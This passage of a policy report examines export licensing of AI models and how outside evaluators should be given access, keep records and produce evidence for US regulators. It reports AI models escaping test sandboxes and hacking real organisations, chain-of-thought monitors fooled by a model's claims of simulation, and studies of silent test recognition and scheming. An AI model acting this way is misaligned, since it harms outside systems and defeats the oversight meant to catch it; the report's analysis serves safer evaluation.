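Outsiders with AL3 access could in principle reconstruct parts of the model from its activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering internal parameters and even weights. A controlled interface lowers this risk.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves the system. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the limit is a gigabyte a day, copying out the whole model would take about 1,000 days. The limit wouldn't protect a short secret, such as a filter's threshold, so someone would still have to review what the team takes away.

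For the most sensitive work, the team could use a secure room at the developer's offices, where it could read internal test reports without receiving copies. Other industries use such rooms for confidential documents, with escorts, staff screening and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks.

Under this arrangement, evaluators may be unable to use their own software, and an escort who watches the screen learns what they are testing. The escort should therefore come from the developer's security staff and have no part in training the model. Evaluators should also be able to install their tools in advance and take their conclusions off site.

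A *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner, could protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test. The developer puts in the weights, the evaluator puts in its questions, and only the agreed results come out, so neither can copy what the other put in. Charnock and colleagues report that, for now, all parties have to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this sort need to become more efficient before they can reliably handle very large computations.

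### Sending encrypted files

The rule that would let the German engineer take his notes home in an encrypted file is section 734.18 of the EAR. BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* sets four conditions for technology or software:

- It must be unclassified.
- It must have end-to-end encryption, so that nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can read it.
- The encryption must meet a US government standard known as FIPS 140-2, together with official guidance on managing keys, or be at least as effective.
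- Nobody may intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. Data that merely passes through such a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there.

This is the text as of January 2025. The November 2026 rule amended the same part of the regulations, so a developer should check the current wording.

If these conditions hold, the London team can keep an encrypted archive with a cloud company. A foreign technician at that company who can access the file but not decrypt it hasn't received an export. But if the company holds the key, perhaps to scan files for viruses, the encryption no longer meets the conditions, because BIS doesn't allow the sender or recipient to give a third party the means of decryption.

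The file can be unencrypted inside the recipient's own security boundary, as long as that boundary lies within one country. If the team's London office decrypts a controlled document and sends it unencrypted to a colleague in Dublin, the provision doesn't cover that second transfer.

As with the engineer's notes, reading the document still requires any licence that its contents need. BIS's *Transfer of access information* also requires that licence for handing over a password or key, if the person doing so knows that this will release the contents without the licence. The provision covers object code, so a developer that needs a licence to send its weights couldn't avoid it by calling them object code and sending the key separately.

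The encryption provision is harder to apply to a secure enclave in London. BIS lets the sender and the recipient be the same person, so the developer could argue that it is only sending the encrypted weights to itself. But the provision covers "sending, taking, or storing", and the enclave also has to decrypt the weights to run them. If the weights needed a licence, relying on encryption would therefore be risky, even if nobody in London could look inside the enclave. Keeping the enclave in California avoids this problem.

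Most model weights do not appear to need an export licence at the moment, so the encryption provision matters more for listed technology, such as a method for making a toxin. Encrypting everything else is still sensible, because a competitor could use a stolen transcript whether or not it was export-controlled.

### Keeping and destroying results

Destroying sensitive test data as soon as possible, as is usually advised, can erase evidence of incidents that haven't yet been noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during a test the previous January. Anthropic's first search had missed the transcripts, and it found them only while collecting material for METR to review. If it had deleted test records after six months, it might never have learned of the incident.

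The London team should delete its working copies when the evaluation ends, but keep an encrypted archive for several years and log each time someone opens it. The team could remove dangerous methods from any version it shares more widely. The EAR generally require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, so a contract requiring everyone to destroy everything could also create a legal problem.

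Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how to share transcripts after an accident. The affected company will want to see what happened on its systems, but the transcript may contain the developer's secrets and working instructions for an attack.

### When a test reaches real systems

The January break-in was one of several accidents in which a model being tested got into real computers. OpenAI disclosed the best-known case in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

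The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in six of those runs broke into the systems of three organisations. Irregular had built the test environments for all six. Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break through a barrier to reach the internet, because someone had left the connection open by mistake.

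Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. In one test, Irregular's made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

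Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different ones. Irregular and Anthropic each had an interest in describing the failure in a particular way, which is a good reason for an outsider to check their accounts.

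Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the conditions it now asks outside testers to accept when they use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test normally runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator checks the seal before every evaluation.
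- The evaluator first has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- The instructions list what the model may and may not touch. They should tell it not to use the internet, and shouldn't merely claim that there isn't any.
- A monitor watches the model during the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

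These precautions take time, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check the environment. A short evaluation can therefore be less safe as well as less thorough. The 20 business days in AL1 would help with both.

A sealed environment also makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that a cyberattack evaluation sometimes needs internet access because real attackers use the internet. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the July test that went wrong. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted area, which seems a reasonable condition to ask of the evaluator.

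Monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity as suspicious. Anthropic later tested some monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor should therefore check network traffic as well as what the model writes. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably.

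Monitoring is also of little use if staff don't stop a test when they need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents moving through the network but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger network protections, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents.

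Developers can't just wait for better-behaved models. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. They always noted first that the environment was simulated, so the figures may overstate the danger in real systems.

Anthropic was right to stop the tests in July, since it didn't yet know how many more accidents there had been. But the pause shows how a genuine security problem can leave a developer as the only judge of when outsiders may test its models. A contract should specify who can stop an evaluation and what has to happen before it resumes. It should also require that the evaluator get back any lost testing days before the model is released.

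### How much depth is worth the risk

Developers' objections to deeper access are stronger after these incidents. Anthropic spent the spring reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. An outside evaluator with deep access would add accounts and need staff to supervise it. A long evaluation may also delay a release, or the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

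Evaluators argue that a shallow test can give false comfort, because finding nothing may only mean that they tested the model poorly. Shallow access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if evaluators have no time to repeat a surprising result. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

Anthropic's own investigation supports the evaluators. In July, Anthropic relied largely on what the models had written and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. It later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as serious misalignment and accepts that its claims about what the models believed were too strong.

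Examining the model's internals contributed much less, and Anthropic calls the evidence from it weak. Rerunning a transcript with altered evidence requires time and control over what the model sees, but not access to its activations. At least in this case, most of the benefit came from a method that would expose few of the developer's secrets.

Outside reviewers' access also needs to cover the right period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the alert of 27 June. Under Anthropic's broader agreement, METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

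Charnock and colleagues believe that companies could provide AL2 today. This seems right for a new frontier model, since outsiders have already had most of the kinds of access in AL2 at some point. AL3 makes sense for now in a secure room or through a tightly limited interface, when a specific worry such as sandbagging justifies it. AL1 is enough for a small update, provided evaluators actually get the 20 days.

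| Level | Main safeguards | Findings it can support | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: questions and answers | Named and vetted staff; temporary accounts; a technology control plan; protected logs; a sealed and monitored test environment; an encrypted archive | The model can do something dangerous, or its safeguards have an obvious weakness; finding nothing proves little | The version that doesn't refuse, dangerous answers in transcripts, and the evaluator's questions if the developer reads the logs |
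| AL2: probabilities and retraining | Those for AL1, plus limits on probability data, retrained copies that stay on the developer's servers, and a small group for filter weaknesses | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, and how its safeguards withstand a well-informed attack | Some details of the model's design, ways round its filters, and the evaluator's training data |
| AL3: the model's internals | Those for AL2, plus a secure room or controlled interface, limits on outgoing data, and enclaves where they are practical | Hidden abilities, possible sandbagging, and errors in the company's own test reports | Whatever evaluators remember, and parts of the model that they could reconstruct if the limits fail |

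## What evidence evaluators would have to supply

Suppose the London team has tested the model that the Californian developer wants to send to Toronto. With the safeguards off, the model broke into a simulated power-station control system in 7 of 20 attempts. With them on, it refused all 300 of the team's attempts to get the same help. BIS officials, who did not see the tests, now have to decide whether to license the export.

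Before relying on these results, BIS needs to know who ran the tests and whether they tested the model going to Toronto. It also needs a method that the team fixed in advance, results that someone else could repeat, and findings that bear on the risk the licence is about. A chip laboratory has to show much the same things, but most are easier to show for a chip.

### Who did the test

Like the laboratories that certify H200 chips, an evaluator should have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It should disclose how much of its income comes from the developer and what else it sells the developer, such as environments for training models. Its contract should let it send its report to BIS without the developer's edits.

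An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses and pays them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were much less likely to report that a factory met the pollution limit when it didn't, and the factories then polluted less.

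BIS could copy much of this. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one for each application, while the developer pays a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result. Because ECRA bans licence fees, the money should go through an independent escrow agent rather than BIS. A draw needs a long list, though, and few teams can test attacks on power stations. If there are only two or three, the developer could choose one and BIS could have another repeat part of the work.

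Competence is harder to judge than independence. A good check would be to give evaluators a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they find it. Researchers already build such models, called *model organisms*. Evaluators should also show that their methods work on the particular model they are testing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models can tell tests from real use. It found that questions which brought out this ability in one model could do little better than chance with another.

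A competent team may still lack the access it needs to do the job. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, which requires enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under evaluation. An evaluator without that access should decline to certify the result.

### Whether it was the same model

Under BIS's Part 750, a licence covers only the item described in the application, so BIS needs evidence about that item. The usual way to identify a large file is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The developer can put the hash in its application, the evaluator can put it in the report, and the hosting company can recompute it in Toronto.

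The London team has no copy of the weights, so it has to trust the developer about which model is running on the server in California. A dishonest developer could connect the team to a less dangerous model. To prevent this, an outside custodian could compute a hash of the weights, load them onto the test server, and log everyone who handles them until the export.

The team could also record the model's next-word probabilities for a few hundred secret prompts and check that the copy in Toronto gives nearly the same numbers. (They may not match exactly, because different chips can round numbers differently.)

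The report may need more than one hash. If the developer retrained the model to stop it from refusing requests, the version that broke into the simulated power station has different weights from the one going to Toronto. The developer should document how it made the test version, so that BIS can judge whether the result applies to the Toronto version.

The team should also record which filters and standing instructions were in place, since the 300 refusals may have depended on those more than on the weights. If the hosting company later compresses the weights to save money, the hash will change, and the model's behaviour may too.

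### Whether the method was fixed and the result repeatable

A developer could pay for several tests and report only the best one to BIS. Suppose the safeguards fail, on average, once in every 100 attempts. A run of 300 attempts then has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. If the developer pays for ten such runs, it has roughly a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one with no failures.

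The team should therefore give a custodian a sealed plan before testing starts. The plan should state the questions, the number of attempts, the model's settings, what counts as a failure and when the team will stop. The report should list every run, including those the team abandoned. Some of the best testing is improvised, because good testers follow up strange answers. The plan can allow for this, as long as the report separates planned tests from improvised ones.

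A second team won't get identical results, because models choose their words partly at random. Seven successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 59 per cent, so a second team that gets 5 or 10 successes in 20 hasn't contradicted the first. But the second team needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to older versions important for this reason. Such access also makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

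Even a repeatable result may not show BIS whether the model would "materially help" an attacker, to use the wording of the sample condition for Toronto. For comparison, the team should give the same 20 tasks to models that anyone can download. If one of those models succeeds six times, the test gives no clear reason to stop the export.

### Three hundred chips and three hundred attempts

A laboratory that samples chips can use the formula that gives the chance of seeing a rare behaviour, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here p is the share of chips in the batch that have a defect, such as running faster than the application states, and n is the number the laboratory picks at random. If 1 per cent are defective and the laboratory tests 300, its chance of finding at least one is:

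1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In a batch of 1,000, the chance rises to about 97 per cent, because the laboratory never picks the same chip twice. The sample is much less useful for rarer defects. If one chip in 1,000 is too fast, the laboratory has only a 26 per cent chance of finding one. An order of 100,000 would contain about 100 such chips, too few to matter much to China's AI industry.

For the model, the team observed no failures and wants to know how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. It looks for the rate at which 300 clean attempts in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

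(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The team can report a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. If the safeguards failed more often than that, a run this long with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below the bound.

The figure for models is much weaker evidence than the figure for chips, though the two look equally reassuring, because a model's failure rate depends on what people ask, while a chip's TPP is the same whoever buys it. The upper bound applies only to the kinds of request the team tried. A criminal will look for requests that work, and can keep trying. Even if the safeguards fail only 1 per cent of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who finds wording that works can reuse it and post it online.

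The team's attempts may not be independent either. If it wrote 30 requests and sent each one ten times, and the model always responds to a given request the same way, the team has effectively run only 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 9.5 per cent.

### When the model notices the test

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers programmed to recognise emissions tests. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among closed models, the newest in each company's family did best. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It did not test whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

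A model that recognises a test may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two versions of Claude. When AISI asked the models after each interaction, the detection rate was 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

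Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect this silent recognition inside a model. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a § sign in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of methods for reading the model's internal activations, and none consistently did better than chance. Even with full access to the internals, the London team probably couldn't certify that the model hadn't recognized the test.

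The trained model used the sign in 99.7 per cent of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5 per cent of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Some safety tests may therefore be harder to recognise than exams, at least for a model of this size.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. This difference is only a correlation, and the model wasn't always careful when it seemed to suspect a test. In one episode, it concluded that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead.

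A model's beliefs about a test's purpose also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B prompts from FORTRESS, a set of questions about security and public-safety risks. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The researchers then inserted such thoughts into the model's reasoning, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed its compliance in the direction they had predicted.

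*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes similar experiments from 2025, in which thinking about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

On the other side, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports suppressing test awareness inside several models and finding no evidence that awareness had distorted their self-preservation scores. Such experiments are hard to interpret, whatever the result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that changing a model's internals to suppress awareness may also affect its tendency to refuse. If the model then behaves worse, awareness may not have been the cause.

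Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average test score can't reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, however many runs it includes. In their example, a model seems to pass because it schemes in 5 per cent of test runs and the safe limit is 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that it schemes 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, its real rate would be 25 per cent, well over the limit.

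Under TRACE, a proposed audit protocol, the auditor compares the model's behaviour in settings that look like tests with its behaviour in settings that look like ordinary use, and reports only the conclusions that the comparison supports. The London team could disguise half of its attempts as routine work at a power company, with realistic files and emails.

Success at a dangerous task is good evidence of what a model can do, even if the model detected the test. The 7 break-ins are therefore firmer evidence than the 300 refusals, though they may understate the model's ability if it limited its performance.

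### What the evidence has to prove

An H200 passes its laboratory test by meeting a specification, and evaluators can check some facts about a model in the same way. They can check that the hosting company in Toronto has installed a filter and keeps logs, or that the model refuses at least 99 per cent of a fixed list of requests. These checks are cheap and clear, but a developer can train its model specifically to refuse the requests on the list.

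If a developer claims that its model is too weak to be dangerous, BIS could ask for evidence that a serious search found no dangerous capability. The evaluator would remove the safeguards, retrain the model to bring out its abilities and have skilled people try to use it for an attack. One success would disprove the claim, as the 7 break-ins do here. If the search finds nothing, the report should state how long it took, what access the team had and what it tried.

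A developer whose model is dangerous could still make a *safety case*, a written argument that something is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. For Toronto, the developer might argue that the hosting company's filter stops nearly all attacks, that its monitor catches most of the rest, and that thieves couldn't copy the weights.

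The evaluator would test each claim and look for ways the safeguards could fail together. If the filter misses 1 per cent of attacks and the monitor misses 10 per cent of what the filter lets through, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But if any disguise that fools the filter also fools the monitor, one in 100 succeeds.

A safety case is the best fit for a dangerous model because it also covers the people and computers around the model. But it gives the developer the most room for persuasive writing, and BIS would need staff who could find its flaws within weeks. BIS should probably ask for a safety case only when the evaluator has found a dangerous capability, and use specifications for things an inspector can simply check, such as logs.

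### When evaluators disagree

Suppose BIS has another team repeat the work, and this team gets past the safeguards twice in 300 attempts. BIS should first find out whether the two teams tested the same version, with the same access and the same definition of failure, rather than average their reports. If they did, the reports are easy to reconcile, because even if the true failure rate is 2 in 300, a run of 300 attempts would produce no failures about 13 per cent of the time.

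BIS should then have the first team repeat the two successful attacks. If they work again, they show that the safeguards can be bypassed, however many refusals the first team recorded. If they fail, someone should check the transcripts for a grading mistake. A third evaluator is worth the expense only if a specific question remains after these steps.

The teams may agree about what the model did but disagree about whether its help was "material". BIS should make that policy judgement itself. An applicant can address the interagency committee in person when departments disagree. Part 750 gives evaluators no such right, so BIS would have to ask both teams to explain their findings. If the disagreement remains at the deadline, BIS could grant a short-term licence limited to a few named customers.

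### Liability for the report

BIS's *Part 764*, in its December 2025 text, prohibits concealing a material fact or making false or misleading statements to BIS, whether directly or "indirectly through any other person". If the developer had secretly connected the London team to a less dangerous model, it would have violated this rule through the team's honest report.

The prohibition covers everyone, so an evaluator that left out nine bad runs could violate it too. Criminal penalties for wilful violations include a fine of up to $1 million. BIS might find it hard to collect a fine from a London charity, but it could cut the charity off from American technology.

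Anyone who has made a statement to BIS, including an evaluator, must report a material change in the facts as soon as they learn of it. If the London team discovers in March that its software counted some successful attacks as refusals, it should tell BIS immediately, and its contract must not require the developer's permission to do so.

These rules may make some evaluators reluctant to sign anything. Evaluators can reduce the risk by certifying only what they did and saw, such as "no failures in 300 attempts with these requests", rather than certifying that a model is safe.

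### Keeping the records

BIS's *Part 762* (text of August 2026) requires the developer to keep export records, including contracts, notes and correspondence, for five years from the latest of the export, any later reexport or transfer that the developer knows about, and the end of the transaction. The developer must let BIS inspect these records at no charge. If BIS has asked for a record, nobody may destroy it without written permission, even after the five years.

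These rules are poorly suited to evaluation evidence. They mainly cover people who take part in an export, and a London team that only tests the model may not count as taking part. They also exempt an "inspection certificate" and a "goods quality certificate". BIS presumably meant ordinary trade paperwork, but a developer could argue that the exemption covers an evaluator's certificate. The rules also don't clearly require anyone to keep the tested version of the model, and without it nobody can repeat the test.

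BIS should write into the licence that the developer and the evaluator must keep the weights and their hash, the sealed plan, every transcript, the grading and the log of who handled the model. Part 762 already requires companies that store copies of records electronically to preserve the original image and log who changed what and when, and the same rule would suit transcripts.

### Who can read the report

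ECRA's confidentiality rule, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, would cover an evaluator's report. The government would have to withhold the report from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decided that releasing it was in the national interest. The chair or ranking minority member of the relevant congressional committee can request it, but the committee can't publish it unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. BIS can also share the report with other agencies.

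Confidentiality makes it easier for a developer to reveal its weaknesses, but it also keeps the result from other customers and from researchers who might spot a mistake. The law restricts what the government may publish. Whether the evaluator can publish its own findings will depend mostly on its contract, and on export controls if the findings contain controlled technology. BIS could require a short public summary that gives the evaluator's name, the version tested, the kinds of tests run and the main result.

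### After the model changes

Part 750 requires a replacement licence if the exporter wants to ship something different from what BIS approved. This rule is easy to apply to chips, but developers may update a model every few weeks. Adding a filter or connecting the model to the internet can also change what people can do with it, even if the weights stay the same. BIS should specify in the licence which changes require a new test.

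| Reason for a new test | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | Every new version, however small | Many needless tests, and none when only the filters or tools change |
| A fixed interval, such as six months | Gradual changes and newly discovered attacks | A version released the day after a test can go untested for months |
| A higher score on a named test | Large gains in ability | The developer can train the model to score just below the limit |
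| A new tool, filter or group of users | New dangers from the same weights | BIS has to rely on the developer or the host to report the change |
| A serious incident | Failures in real use that the tests missed | Someone may already have suffered harm |

Combining short tests with full evaluations would work best. Any change to the weights could require a short test. A full evaluation could be required after a large gain in ability, a new tool or a serious incident, and at least once a year. BIS's January rule already requires exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment. A developer could give BIS a similar list of changes with each new version of a model.

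A short test detects only large changes. If an update raises the failure rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the team would need nearly 700 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The team also needs to check any apparent improvement, because a version that refuses more often may only have become better at recognising the test questions. It should therefore keep some questions that it has never used on any version.

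If the new version fails, BIS can revoke the licence, but the weights will still be on the servers in Toronto. The original licence should therefore require the hosting company to return to the last approved version within a day and delete the one that failed.
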